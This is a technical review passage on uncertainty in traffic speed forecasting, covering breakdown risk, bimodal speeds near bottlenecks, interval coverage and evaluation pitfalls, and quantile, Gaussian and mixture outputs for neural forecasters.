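Traffic control shifts the breakdown curve, which gives the risk of a breakdown at each flow. When variable speed limits slowed the approaching traffic, the risk at a given flow fell by 40% to 50%. The number of breakdowns fell by only a quarter, to 39 in 20 days, partly because busy intervals without a jam became 28% more common. An agency that changes the control at a site therefore has to refit the curve.

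According to Mikolasek, the usual way of fitting these curves, the Kaplan-Meier method, is also wrong. The method comes from survival studies, where a patient who died at 80 was also at risk at 60. But a traffic record of 112 cars gives no information about the risk at 56. The method still counted 6,445 records as exposed to the risk at 56 cars, when only 298 had that flow. It therefore underestimates the risk at low flows and overestimates it at high ones. Its predicted breakdown counts had a weighted average error of 30%, against 6% for Mikolasek's corrected method.

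Even a sound method needs records of many breakdowns to estimate breakdown risk accurately. In *Reliability of stochastic capacity estimates* (2026), Mikolasek simulated traffic with a known breakdown curve, then estimated the curve from the simulated records. With about 50 breakdowns, the estimated risks had an average error of about 16%. With 100, the average error was about 10%, but errors could still reach 30%. Mikolasek recommends at least 100 to 200 breakdowns. A site where traffic breaks down every weekday would supply 100 in 20 weeks, but one with a breakdown once a month would take more than eight years. Agencies can pool records from similar sites, but the sites may be less similar than they look.

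### One likely speed or two

Once a queue forms, vehicles leave it at a lower rate than the road carried just before, which engineers call the capacity drop. Demand that the road could handle a minute earlier now exceeds its capacity, so the queue grows, the jam sustains itself, and speeds between free flow and congestion tend not to last.

Traffic just upstream of a bottleneck often has two likely future speeds, perhaps 65 mph if it keeps flowing and 15 mph if it breaks down. Just downstream, vehicles accelerate out of the queue, so speeds stay fairly high either way. If demand on a stretch of road never approaches capacity and no queue reaches it, there is only one likely speed.

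Past speeds show the same contrast. When Wang and colleagues pooled all the sensors in their data, the speed distribution had a single peak near 60 to 65 mph. Individual congestion-prone sensors had two peaks, near 18 and 65 mph, with few readings between 30 and 40 mph. On the Chicago route described earlier, Sokolov and Soyer separated travel times into a free-flow group averaging 19 minutes and a congested group averaging 31 minutes.

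Even at a congestion-prone sensor whose past speeds have two peaks, a forecast is bimodal only when the information available when it is issued leaves real doubt about whether traffic will be free-flowing or congested. At 3 a.m. or in the middle of a long jam, such a sensor has only one likely speed for the next hour.

Many models can't represent that doubt. *Uncertainty Quantification for Traffic Forecasting* (2022) acknowledges that traffic data can have several modes, but for simplicity assumes a single bell curve for each sensor and time. Suppose there is an 80% chance of 65 mph and a 20% chance of 15 mph. The mean is 55 mph and the standard deviation is 20 mph, so the bell curve's 90% interval runs from 22 to 88 mph. This interval includes speeds that hardly anyone will drive and leaves out the jam, so it covers 80% of outcomes instead of 90%.

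### What signals add on city streets

Traffic signals can split travel times into separate groups even when traffic is light. A driver might cross a block in 30 seconds on green and 75 seconds on red, with few trips taking a time in between. *Modelling arterial travel time distribution using copulas* (2020) represents the travel time on each segment as a mixture of three bell curves, using 4,495 trips along a 586-metre stretch of Leopoldstraße in Munich with two signalized junctions.

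In *Arriving on time* (2013), single-mode models overestimated the median and variance of travel times on city arterials because they couldn't represent the difference between trips with and without stops. Models with several modes fitted the recorded trips fairly well.

How much the variation in speed between red and green lights affects a forecast depends on the quantity being forecast. In the simulated city of *Self-organization of traffic jams in cities*, average speed rises during green and falls during red, reaching zero if the red is long enough. With a 90-second signal cycle, a five-minute average covers three or four greens, which removes most of that variation. But a single red light can still delay a fire engine that has no signal priority. A prediction interval for five-minute average speed will therefore usually be too narrow when converted to the travel time of one vehicle.

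Speed thresholds from freeways don't work on city streets either. Under the 55 mph rule, a street with a 30 mph limit would never be in free flow. A better measure compares demand with what the green light can serve:

degree of saturation = (demand × cycle length) / (saturation flow × green time),

where saturation flow is the rate at which vehicles would cross if the light stayed green. With 600 vehicles an hour, a 90-second cycle, a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour and 36 seconds of green, the ratio is 0.83. Queues typically start to form somewhere above 0.85 to 0.9, so 5% more demand would bring this street to the edge. Near that level, some greens clear the queue and others leave vehicles behind. If the ratio stays above 1, the queue grows until it spills back.

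### How predictable motorway speeds are

In *How predictable are macroscopic traffic states*, Li, Knoop and van Lint (2024) investigated whether a better model could narrow the wide forecast intervals near bottlenecks. They divided nine motorways around Amsterdam into 193 links of 400 metres and averaged speed and flow over four-minute steps. Their models used the past hour to forecast the next 40 minutes. They trained the models on data from 2018 and tested them on data from March to May of 2019 and 2022, before and after the pandemic lockdowns.

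They trained 15 graph neural networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each one predicted a full distribution of speed, and the total variance then splits into two parts:

total variance = average of the networks' variances + variance of the networks' means.

The average of the networks' variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains given these inputs. The variance of their means estimates epistemic uncertainty, because networks trained on too few similar cases tend to predict different means.

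Aleatoric uncertainty was much larger than epistemic uncertainty at every horizon and in both test periods. Averaging 15 networks instead of using one reduced the mean absolute error in 2019 only from 5.95 to 5.76 km/h. The networks' full distributions differed more from each other in 2022, which indicates that traffic was less like the training data. The errors were still smaller than in 2019, perhaps because there was less congestion.

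The uncertainty also depended on the predicted speed in the same way across the network. It was low when the model predicted free flow or a jam, and highest when it predicted 50 to 60 km/h (31 to 37 mph). To find out why, the researchers trained another model that gives a probability for each 1 km/h step, so its forecast distribution can take any shape. In an example from one link, the distribution had a single narrow peak at short horizons and gradually split into two at longer ones, one for congestion and one for free flow. A model that allows only one peak puts the mean between these two, at a speed that rarely lasts. A forecast of 55 km/h near a bottleneck may therefore mean that the actual speed is likely to be either much lower or much higher.

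Li, Knoop and van Lint conclude that neither more speed and flow data nor more complex models will improve these forecasts much. How traffic develops depends on sudden braking and lane changes, which four-minute averages don't record. They recommend adding other kinds of data, such as vehicle trajectories.

That conclusion may be too strong. Fifteen networks with the same design and inputs can agree and still share a mistake, and the method then counts that model error as randomness in the traffic. The researchers say their result is conditional on this model and needs testing on other networks. They also kept only moments when some link was slower than 40 km/h within 20 minutes before or after. Some of those moments qualified because of a jam that had yet to form, so breakdowns are probably more common in their sample than in everyday operation. The split into two outcomes is better supported,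 because it matches both the capacity drop and the record of past speeds.

### Three foundation models in transitions

Wang and colleagues measured prediction intervals in these conditions for three time series foundation models, Chronos-T5-Base, Chronos-Bolt-Small and Moirai-1.1-R-Base, without retraining them on traffic. They took the 50 sensors with the most training readings below 25 mph from each of METR-LA and PEMS-BAY, and drew three random sets of 30 from each pool. They ran 50 test windows for each set, with 14 hours of history as input and forecasts for 15, 30 and 60 minutes ahead.

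For comparison, they also built a historical lookup that uses no forecasting model. It takes a sensor's current speed and samples from the speeds that followed similar readings in the training data.

The three models' forecasts an hour ahead had average errors of about 6 mph in Los Angeles and 3 mph in the Bay Area. During transitions, the errors rose to about 10 and 11 mph, respectively. The lookup did about as well in transitions, so neither approach could predict which way traffic would go. Overall, the lookup was far less accurate than the models in Los Angeles, with an error of 12.9 mph, but almost as accurate in the Bay Area, with an error of 3.11 mph against 3.04 to 3.09 for the models. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe it as much less accurate in general.

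The models' 90% intervals covered close to 90% of outcomes in free flow and moderately less in congestion. Coverage was much lower during transitions, falling to 54.9% for Chronos-Bolt on PEMS-BAY.

An average over all conditions can hide a failure of this size. In the invented example below, overall coverage is exactly 90%.

| Regime | Share of cases | Coverage | Contribution to overall coverage | Misses per 1,000 forecasts |
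|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free flow | 80% | 95% | 76.0% | 40 |
| Transition | 12% | 60% | 7.2% | 48 |
| Congestion | 8% | 85% | 6.8% | 12 |
| All | 100% | | 90.0% | 100 |

Nearly half of the misses occur in the 12% of cases where traffic is changing. An agency that checked only the last row of the table would not see this and would approve the forecast.

Newer models may do better, but the published averages don't show whether they do, because Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues don't split their coverage figures for Chronos-2 by regime. Chronos-2 has the advantage of comparing sensors with one another, whereas Wang and colleagues gave their models one sensor at a time. Those models therefore had no information about a queue growing at the next sensor downstream, which is strong evidence of what is coming.

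### Wider intervals or a second mode

Wang and colleagues then tried to repair the intervals without retraining the models. Two of their corrections change only the intervals' width, using adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which widens later intervals after a miss and narrows them after hits. One keeps a single setting for all conditions, and the other a separate setting for each regime.

Their own method, bimodal mixture augmentation, adds the missing mode. It starts with 100 sample speeds that represent the model's forecast. From a sensor's training data, it estimates the chance that traffic at the current speed will be in a different regime an hour later. It then replaces some of the samples with speeds from the historical lookup, replacing more when that chance is higher and almost none in steady free flow. If a model's samples all lie between 50 and 65 mph but jams often followed similar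 readings in the past, some of the new samples will be near 15 mph, and the lower end of the interval may move down to include them.

The table gives coverage in transitions an hour ahead, for a nominal 90%.

| Dataset and model | Unadjusted | ACI, one setting | ACI by regime | Mixture | Mixture and ACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA, Chronos-T5 | 68.2% | 71.3% | 70.7% | 78.3% | 81.9% |
| METR-LA, Chronos-Bolt | 68.6% | 69.7% | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.3% |
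| METR-LA, Moirai | 80.3% | 80.9% | 81.6% | 84.1% | 84.5% |
| PEMS-BAY, Chronos-T5 | 65.0% | 65.5% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 77.2% |
| PEMS-BAY, Chronos-Bolt | 54.9% | 56.1% | 57.5% | 71.2% | 73.6% |
| PEMS-BAY, Moirai | 71.6% | 72.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 74.9% |

For the two Chronos models, the mixture method raised coverage by 10 to 16 percentage points, far more than either width correction did. For Moirai it added 3 to 4 points, and on PEMS-BAY the regime-specific width correction did equally well. No combination reached 90% coverage. The mixture method also made the intervals about 50% to 80% wider, so a 20 mph interval would grow to between 30 and 36 mph.

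An interval around 40 mph can cover outcomes near both 15 and 65 mph if it is widened enough, for example to 10 to 70 mph, but a slight widening misses both. Wang and colleagues argue that changing the width can't fix an interval with the wrong shape, yet their own method also produces a single, wider range. Its advantage is that it widens the interval when the sensor's history suggests a change of regime, while ACI with one setting adjusts to misses from all conditions together. ACI also adjusts gradually, one outcome at a time, and 50 test windows gave it little time to adapt.

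The mixture also gives an estimate of the chance of a jam, an advantage that coverage doesn't measure. If 12 of the 100 adjusted samples are below 25 mph, the forecast gives a 12% chance of such a speed, which an operator can compare with a threshold. This probability must be checked separately against how often jams occur, but Wang and colleagues report only coverage and average error. A model whose output layer is itself a mixture could supply such a probability directly.

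The exact percentages are less certain than they look in the table. Two random sets of 30 sensors from the same 50 share 18 on average, and neighbouring sensors often jam in the same rush hour, so the tests contain fewer independent breakdowns than one would expect from the number of forecasts. The researchers also used only 10 windows to choose the strength of the mixture.

### Groups formed after the outcome

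A bigger problem is that Wang and colleagues assign each forecast to a regime based on the speeds that later occurred, which nobody knows when the forecast is issued. Low coverage in groups formed this way doesn't prove that the intervals are miscalibrated.

A prediction interval can be perfectly calibrated for the information available and still miss every traffic breakdown. Suppose a forecaster has exactly the same information on 1,000 mornings, and traffic breaks down on 50 of them. The speed is about 15 mph on those 50 mornings and between 58 and 70 mph on the other 950, including 50 when it is above 68. A 90% interval of 58 to 68 mph then has exactly the right coverage, with 900 outcomes inside, 50 below and 50 above. If an evaluator sorts the mornings by what happened, however, coverage is 94.7% on the mornings without a breakdown and zero on the mornings with one.

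A calibrated 90% interval misses at most 10% of all mornings, so if breakdowns occur on 20% of mornings, it can miss at most half of them. In general, if an outcome makes up a share g of all cases, the interval must cover at least 1 − 0.10 / g of the cases with that outcome.

In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show that judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes can favour a bad forecaster. They simulated one forecaster who made the best possible use of the available information and another who always added a large constant to that forecast. Their mean absolute errors were 0.64 and 2.51 over all cases, but 1.35 and 1.16 among the highest 5% of outcomes, where the exaggerated forecast appeared better. An agency that scored its traffic forecasts only on days with jams would reward a model for predicting jams every day.

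*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives a simpler example from shop sales. Every item that sold nothing on a given day had a forecast above zero, because nobody forecasts negative sales. An evaluator who looks only at those items will find that all the forecasts were too high, however good they were. Likewise, when traffic turns out to move at 3 mph, almost every forecast of its speed will have been too high.

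Some of the shortfall from 90% coverage in transitions seems to come from grouping by outcome. The historical lookup draws from what followed similar speeds in the past, so it should be roughly calibrated for the current speed if traffic patterns haven't changed. Yet it covered only about 82% of outcomes in transitions. With 82% as a rough benchmark, the unadjusted intervals from Moirai on METR-LA look about right at 80.3%, but those from Chronos-Bolt on PEMS-BAY are still 27 points short.

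A calibrated forecast that misses many outcomes in transitions must cover more than the nominal share elsewhere, as in the example with 94.7% coverage on mornings without a breakdown. Wang and colleagues found coverage only close to 90% in free flow and below 90% in congestion. If transitions made up a fifth of the cases and coverage was 90% in all the others, Chronos-Bolt's overall coverage on the PEMS-BAY sensors would be 83%. So overall coverage also indicates that at least some of these intervals were probably too narrow, though by less than the 54.9% coverage in transitions suggests.

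Low coverage during breakdowns is a warning for an operator even when calibration is perfect. If diverting traffic is worthwhile whenever the chance of breakdown exceeds 3%, the operator in the example should divert on all 1,000 mornings. The interval of 58 to 68 mph does not show whether the chance is that high, so it is unsuitable for that decision.

### Groups formed at issue time

Lerch and colleagues conclude that evaluators can safely group cases by the forecast, and Tichy recommends the same. Among mornings with a forecast breakdown risk near 10%, about 10% should have a breakdown. Grouping by other information available at issue time is also safe, because a forecaster could have used that information.

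Some mathematical guarantees for coverage also apply to groups of this kind. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) bounds the coverage error within a group by taking the bound for all cases and dividing it by the group's share of those cases. For a group with 2% of the cases, the bound is therefore 50 times the overall one. The result applies only to groups defined by the model's inputs, so it gives no guarantee for a group such as "mornings when traffic broke down".

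A freeway operator could start with groups like these, adjusting the thresholds to each site.

| Group | Information at issue time | Likely future |
|---|---|---|
| Steady free flow | Speed above 55 mph, breakdown risk below 1% over the horizon | One speed |
| At risk | Speed above 55 mph, breakdown risk of 1% or more | Free flow or a jam |
| Approaching queue | Speed above 55 mph, queue growing at the next sensor downstream | A jam, at an uncertain time |
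| Lasting congestion | Speed below 25 mph, demand steady or rising | One low speed |
| Possible recovery | Speed below 25 mph, demand falling | A jam or free flow |
| Intermediate | Speed from 25 to 55 mph | Often unclear |

An operator can estimate a site's breakdown risk from its breakdown curve and predicted flow. Recent changes in flow also help. Li, Knoop and van Lint note that flow near an on-ramp often rises 10 to 20 minutes before speed drops. When a queue is approaching, a sensor's own readings may look exactly like steady free flow, so the operator needs data from neighbouring sensors.

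Suppose the at-risk group contains 200 mornings at one sensor, and traffic broke down on 30 of them. A model that did not account for this risk and predicted only free-flow speeds could cover at most 170 outcomes, or 85%. The shortfall from 90% is an error in the model, because the warning signs were in the data when the forecast was issued. If the group contained only the 30 breakdowns, coverage would be zero whether the risk beforehand had been 15% or 3%. A 90% interval should partly reflect a 15% risk but may leave out a 3% risk.

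The evaluator has to group forecasts using the readings as they stood when each forecast was issued. Agencies often correct faulty values or fill gaps later, sometimes using readings from after the forecast, so groups based on the cleaned data could depend partly on the outcome. The thresholds should also be fixed before anyone sees the results, or the evaluator could adjust them until coverage looks good.

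The same restriction applies to corrections that run live. ACI with a setting for each regime must select a setting when it issues an interval. It can't run in a control room if it identifies the regime from the speeds that follow, as in the evaluation by Wang and colleagues. Their mixture method can run there because it needs only the current speed and the sensor's history.

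## Building a model that forecasts a distribution

Wang and colleagues improved the intervals of trained models by mixing in past speeds. Anyone who can train a model can take a more direct approach and make the network output its uncertainty. This usually requires changing only the last layer, which normally produces one number for each sensor and future step, and the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes.

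### Quantiles

In quantile regression, the network outputs one number for each quantile the user wants. The 5% and 95% quantiles of speed, for example, form a 90% interval. Builders train such a network with the pinball loss. For a quantile level τ, a forecast q and an outcome y, the loss is

τ × (y − q) if the outcome is above the forecast, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is below.

Suppose a model forecasts the 90% quantile of a queue as 43 vehicles. If the queue reaches 50, the loss is 0.9 × 7, or 6.3. If it reaches only 36, the loss is 0.1 × 7, or 0.7. In the green-phase example, where a vehicle left behind added nine times as much delay as a vehicle's worth of unused green, the same errors would add 63 and 7 vehicle-minutes of delay. The delay is ten times the loss in both cases, so training on this loss also minimizes the delay.

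Predicting an interval takes very little extra computation, because one network can output both ends in a single run. But *Uncertainty-Aware Solar Flare Regression* (2026), which uses such a network, notes that the interval's coverage isn't guaranteed. Extreme quantiles are the least reliable. *HRRC on the Farm* (2026), which forecasts delays on satellite links, reports that networks trained this way often fail to capture the tails. A network can also output a 90% quantile that is lower than its 80% quantile, which can't happen in a real distribution, but sorting the outputs fixes this.

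A fine grid of quantiles can show that a range of intermediate speeds is unlikely, which two quantiles can't. If the chance of a jam is 20%, for example, the 15% quantile might be 17 mph and the 25% quantile 60 mph, which leaves only a 10% chance of a speed between 17 and 60 mph.

*Adaptive Modeling of Uncertainties for Traffic Forecasting* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) added a quantile layer to five neural networks and tested them on seven Californian freeway datasets. The unadjusted intervals were meant to cover 90% of outcomes and covered 84% to 90%, depending on the dataset. The paper's method, QuanTraffic, uses errors on held-out data to correct the intervals separately for each sensor and forecast horizon. This brought coverage to between 88% and 93% for every network and dataset.

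Those averages understate the value of a separate correction for each sensor. When all sensors shared one correction, coverage in one test averaged 90.9% but ranged from 45% to 100% at individual sensors. QuanTraffic has two disadvantages: it set aside 40% of the training data for the corrections, and it moves both ends of an interval by the same margin, as the correction by Petelin and colleagues does.

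Wu and colleagues also illustrate the use of an upper bound with an ambulance trip. Two routes have the same forecast time of 13 minutes, but one has an interval of 12 to 20 minutes and the other 12 to 18. The dispatcher should choose the second because its upper bound is lower, even though the route is 0.4 miles longer. Foundation models such as Chronos-2 now output quantiles without local training, but their coverage still needs to be checked at each sensor.

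### One bell curve

A network with a Gaussian output predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each sensor and step. Its 90% interval is μ ± 1.64σ. The training loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the forecast gave a high probability to what happened:

½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

The first term penalizes wide forecasts, and the second penalizes misses that are large compared with σ. Suppose the forecast mean is 60 mph and the actual speed is 50. The loss is 4.5 with a σ of 5 mph, 3.7 with 10 and 4.0 with 20. The loss is lowest when σ equals the size of the miss, so over many similar cases the network learns the typical size of its errors.

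This output also requires almost no extra computation, and it remains common. *When to Trust Memory* (2026) describes a forecaster that outputs a mean and a standard deviation. The main weakness is the fixed shape. In the example with speeds of 65 or 15 mph, a bell curve can have exactly the right mean and standard deviation and still leave out the jam.

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards A Unified Understanding of Uncertainty Quantification in Traffic Flow Forecasting*, compared Gaussian and quantile outputs on four datasets of Californian freeway flows. The Gaussian 95% intervals covered 92% to 95% of outcomes, and the quantile 95% intervals covered 89% to 94%. The Gaussian intervals were also 12% to 17% wider, so the comparison doesn't show that a Gaussian distribution describes the traffic better.

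### Several bell curves

A Gaussian mixture is a weighted sum of bell curves. The network outputs a weight w, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of K curves, and the forecast density at speed x is

p(x) = w₁N(x; μ₁, σ₁) + … + w_K N(x; μ_K, σ_K),

where N is the height of a bell curve at x and the weights add up to 1. The loss is −log p(y). *Graph Convolution Networks for Probabilistic Modeling of Driving Acceleration* (2019) credits the idea of a network with this output to Bishop.

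Suppose a mixture puts 80% of its weight near 65 mph and 20% near 15 mph, with a standard deviation of 3 mph around each. It gives about six times as much density to 65 mph as the single bell curve centred on 55 mph does, and about ten times as much to 15 mph. But if traffic settles at 40 mph, the mixture's loss is about 37, compared with 4 for the single curve. A mixture with components that are too narrow can therefore fail badly when something unusual happens.

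Like the other two outputs, a mixture needs only one network run. It also provides a formula for the whole distribution, so a program can directly calculate the chance of a speed below 25 mph. For this reason, *DiSGMM* (2026), which estimates traffic conditions on road segments, prefers mixtures to diffusion models, which generate samples but no formula. It rejects histograms because rare extreme values make them inaccurate.

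### A score for whole distributions

Coverage tests only the two ends of an interval. To compare entire distributions, forecasters often use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the speed will be at most x. A perfect forecast would have F equal to 0 below the observed speed and 1 from there on. The CRPS is the squared gap between F and this perfect step, added up over all speeds:

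CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx,

where the bracket equals 1 if x is at least y, and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and the score has the units of the forecast, here mph. For a single-value forecast, it equals the absolute error.

The table gives scores for a road with an 80% chance of 65 mph and a 20% chance of 15 mph.

| Forecast | Score if 65 mph | Score if 15 mph | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 mph | 0 | 50 | 10.0 |
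| Bell curve, mean 55, standard deviation 20 | 6.6 | 29.1 | 11.1 |
| 80% at 65 mph, 20% at 15 mph | 2 | 32 | 8.0 |

In the last row, F is 0.2 between 15 and 65 mph. If the speed turns out to be 65 mph, the gap is 0.2 over a range of 50 mph, so the score is 0.2² × 50 = 2. The bell curve scores worse here than a single number, even though its mean and standard deviation are correct.

On roads with one likely speed, a bell curve does much better than a single number. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the best single value has an average error of 0.80σ, while the correct curve has an average CRPS of 0.56σ, which is 29% lower. A model can therefore improve its score by up to 29% by forecasting the spread correctly, even if it predicts the centre no better.

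### Five networks on freeways and in Barcelona

Xiong, Fonod and Geroliminis (2026), in *Unveiling Stochasticity*, tested whether a mixture output improves existing traffic-forecasting networks. They trained five architectures, from a simple baseline to the recent transformer STAEformer, in three versions each: one that predicts a single value, one with a Gaussian output and one with a mixture of five curves. The versions differed only in the last layer and the loss. At the start of training, the five curves had equal weights and evenly spaced means, so together they spanned the usual range of the data.

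The experiments used METR-LA, PEMS-BAY and a new dataset with speeds on 1,570 road segments in 15 square kilometres of central Barcelona. The Barcelona data come from a simulator that models individual vehicles. These data have three-minute steps, and the networks use half an hour of history to forecast the next half hour.

On average, the mixture's CRPS was 27.6% lower than the single-value forecast's. Most of that gain comes from forecasting any distribution instead of a single value. The table shows averages over the five networks, calculated from the published scores. The calibration error is the average gap between nominal level and coverage, for levels from 50% to 95%.

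| Dataset | CRPS reduction, single value to Gaussian | Further reduction, Gaussian to mixture | Calibration error, Gaussian | Calibration error, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | 20% | 10% | 8 points | 1 point |
| PEMS-BAY | 23% | 6% | 3 points | 8 points |
| Barcelona | 23% | 7% | 5 points | 1 point |

The Gaussian alone lowered the score by about 22%, and the mixture scored 7.5% lower than the Gaussian. The 7.5% is the better measure of the gain from using several curves instead of one. The mixture beat the Gaussian for all five networks on all three datasets, and its intervals were 19% to 27% narrower on average.

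On PEMS-BAY, however, the mixture's calibration was worse than the Gaussian's for four of the five networks and equal for the other. Its coverage was generally lower than the Gaussian's, so its intervals must have been too narrow. Xiong and colleagues suggest that Bay Area traffic is closer to a single bell curve. That can't be the whole explanation, because a mixture of five curves can reproduce a single one. The more flexible output may have fitted the training data too closely. In any case, a builder can't assume that the model with the best CRPS also has reliable intervals.

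The single-value networks had lower average absolute errors throughout, but the mixtures had lower root mean squared errors in 14 of 15 comparisons. This is partly because the single-value networks were trained to minimise absolute error, which favours the median, while the researchers used the mean of each mixture as its point forecast.

On one street segment in Barcelona, speeds switched between high and low. The single-value forecast stayed near the middle, while the mixture had one peak around 11 metres per second (25 mph) and another around 2 (4 mph). On another segment, congestion began to build 75 minutes into the simulation. The mixture's forecast showed a congested peak by minute 78, while the single-value forecast was slower to reflect the congestion. These are selected examples, and Xiong and colleagues don't report how often the smaller peak gave a correct or false warning.

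They also tested what happens when only a random 10% of Barcelona's segments have sensors. With the simplest network and more detailed data, the mixture's CRPS rose by 3.5% and the single-value forecast's by 7.5%. When they instead reduced the input from five-second to three-minute readings, the increases were 0.6% and 4.3%. A distribution can widen when information is missing, which limits the damage to its score. But they didn't include a single Gaussian in this test, and it might be just as robust. They also give no coverage figures for the 10% case, and a city would struggle to measure coverage itself because it has no record of the true speeds on streets without sensors.

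### Intervals in two pieces

A mixture can produce an interval that leaves out unlikely speeds in the middle. Xiong and colleagues calculate the density at 500 evenly spaced speeds, then select speeds from most to least likely until their total probability reaches, say, 90%. Neighbouring selected speeds join to form the interval, which can have one or more pieces.

Suppose a mixture puts 30% of its weight on a bell curve centered at 15 mph with a standard deviation of 4 mph, and 70% on one centered at 60 mph with a standard deviation of 2.5 mph. The 90% interval is then 10–20 or 55–65 mph, a total width of 20 mph. The interval between the 5% and 95% quantiles also covers 90% of outcomes, but it runs from 11 to 64 mph, and most of the speeds in it will almost never occur.

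The distribution of traffic speeds can have two peaks. In Californian freeway data, *Shape-Constrained Univariate Density Estimation* (2018) estimated that the distribution of speeds at a flow of 1,400 vehicles per lane per hour peaked at 36 and 59 mph.

An operator who sees a forecast in two pieces knows that traffic will probably either keep flowing or jam, and can prepare for both. It may also be worth waiting for the next forecast, because new readings often show which will happen. In one example from Barcelona, the forecast for the next three minutes had a single sharp peak, while the forecast half an hour ahead had several.

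A signal controller can use the forecast probabilities to compare the average delay under each of its plans. Suppose the normal plan causes 300 vehicle-minutes of delay if traffic flows and 1,500 if it jams, and a plan that holds traffic upstream causes 500 and 900. With a 30% chance of a jam, the average delay is 660 for the normal plan and 620 for the holding plan, so the controller should hold traffic. If the chance of a jam is below 25%, the normal plan is better. If holding traffic also makes a jam less likely, the controller needs a separate forecast for each plan.

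The interval should always be shown with the probability of each outcome. If the chance of a jam in this example fell to 5%, the 90% interval would shrink to a single range, 55–65 mph. The display would no longer show the jam, although 5% is the probability at which the diversion discussed earlier becomes worthwhile.

### What the model itself doesn't know

A network with any of these outputs can still be badly wrong in conditions that its training data didn't include, such as a new road layout, and its interval may not widen. To estimate this epistemic uncertainty, a builder can train an ensemble of networks, such as the 15 that Li, Knoop and van Lint used, and measure how much their forecasts differ. Each member uses the ordinary loss. The main drawback is having to train and run every member, and the method typically fails when they all make the same mistake.

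A Bayesian neural network gives each weight a probability distribution. Its loss combines the fit to the data with a penalty for moving away from an initial assumption about the weights. According to Qian and colleagues, this typically doubles the number of parameters and slows training. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this approach with less computation by randomly switching off some of the network's units on each run. The builder trains one network this way, then runs it perhaps 10 to 50 times per forecast and measures how much the results vary.

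Used alone, these methods produce intervals that are far too narrow because they leave out the randomness of the traffic. Qian and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals covered 34% to 54% of outcomes with dropout and 31% to 50% with a fast form of ensemble. Wu and colleagues found that dropout intervals meant to cover 90% of outcomes on METR-LA covered about 31%. On PEMS-BAY, a Bayesian network's intervals covered 87% of outcomes with one architecture and 22.5% with another.

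Qian and colleagues therefore combined both kinds of uncertainty in one model, DeepSTUQ. They trained a network with a Gaussian output and dropout, then continued training while repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate, which pushes the network towards different solutions. They averaged the weights of ten of these solutions to get a single network that approximates an ensemble. The network combines ten dropout runs into each forecast, then applies a correction derived from held-out data. The table shows the computing requirements on one freeway dataset.

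| | One single-value network | Ensemble of ten | DeepSTUQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time per pass through the data | 25 seconds | 255 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Model size | 0.57 MB | 5.73 MB | 0.75 MB |
| Time to forecast the test set | 3.3 seconds | 27.3 seconds | 33.5 seconds |

DeepSTUQ saves training time and storage but takes slightly longer than the ensemble to make forecasts. Its 95% intervals covered 95.0% to 95.4% of outcomes on the four datasets, and its average errors were 3% to 6% lower than those of the single-value network. Qian and colleagues also found that much more of the uncertainty came from randomness in the traffic than from uncertainty about the model itself. Li, Knoop and van Lint later found the same near Amsterdam.

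Qian and colleagues take the good coverage as evidence that a bell curve describes traffic flow credibly. Marginal coverage can't show that, because intervals of the wrong shape can cover too much in free flow and too little near a breakdown, and the errors can cancel in the average. Xiong and colleagues have since used a mixture of curves, but their single network has no separate measure of model uncertainty. A builder could combine the two ideas by averaging the densities of several mixture networks.

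Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as the data improve. In experiments on traffic data from Madrid, *Measuring the Confidence of Single-Point Traffic Forecasting Models* (2024) found that measured uncertainty fell as the amount, quality and diversity of the data increased. A builder can check this by withholding some of the training data and confirming that the ensemble's members disagree more.

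### Roads that vary together

The mixture layer of Xiong and colleagues treats every segment and time step separately, so its output isn't enough to calculate the chance that a whole route stays open. That calculation requires the covariance, which measures how much the errors on different roads rise and fall together. With 300 sensors and 12 future time steps, a model predicts 3,600 values, which form about 6.5 million pairs, each with its own covariance.

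The model in *RIPCN* (Lv, Lin and colleagues, 2025) predicts the average flow on every road, plus three patterns in which flows across the road network tend to deviate from that average together. On freeway flows from one Californian district (PEMS04), its CRPS was 10% lower than that of the best competing method, a diffusion model, and 23% lower than with Monte Carlo dropout. Lv and colleagues don't report coverage for whole routes, which a dispatcher would need to see before using the forecasts. *Teger* (2026) instead adds a covariance based on the road graph to any network that predicts a mean.

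Diffusion models generate possible futures for all the roads at once, starting from random noise and refining it in steps. A planner can then calculate the share of futures in which every road on a route stays open. But generating the futures is slow. *CoReFlow* reports that one such model needs 600 runs of its neural network for each hour-long future, and proposes a method that needs only one.

*CoReFlow* seems to trade variety among its samples for speed. On its largest dataset, the average error was 18.78 vehicles for one sample and 18.73 for the mean of ten. If the samples differed much, averaging them would cancel out some of the error, as it did for a competing model, whose error fell from 39.0 to 31.1. *CoReFlow*'s CRPS of 18.20 is only 3% below the error of its mean, so the method is close to a single-value forecast.

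### Choosing an output

| Decision or data | Output to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed limit, such as the 95% quantile of a queue | Quantile | Training targets the number the decision uses |
| Freeway flow, or speed on a road far from capacity | Gaussian | There is usually one likely value |
| Ramp metering, or speed near a bottleneck | Mixture | It gives the chance of a jam |
| Several decisions with thresholds that may change | Mixture or a fine grid of quantiles | Users can read off new thresholds without retraining |
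| Short records or a recently changed road | Small ensemble with one of these outputs | Disagreement can reveal gaps in the data |
| Route choice or evacuation | Joint output or whole-route records | Separate forecasts ignore correlation |
| No time or data for local training | Foundation model with quantile outputs | It needs only recent history as input |

*CoReFlow* supports using a simple output for freeway flow. It argues that, once the hour and weekday are known, flows up to an hour ahead cluster around one likely value. It makes this claim only for highway flow. The claim doesn't apply to speed, because the same flow can occur in both free-flowing and congested traffic.

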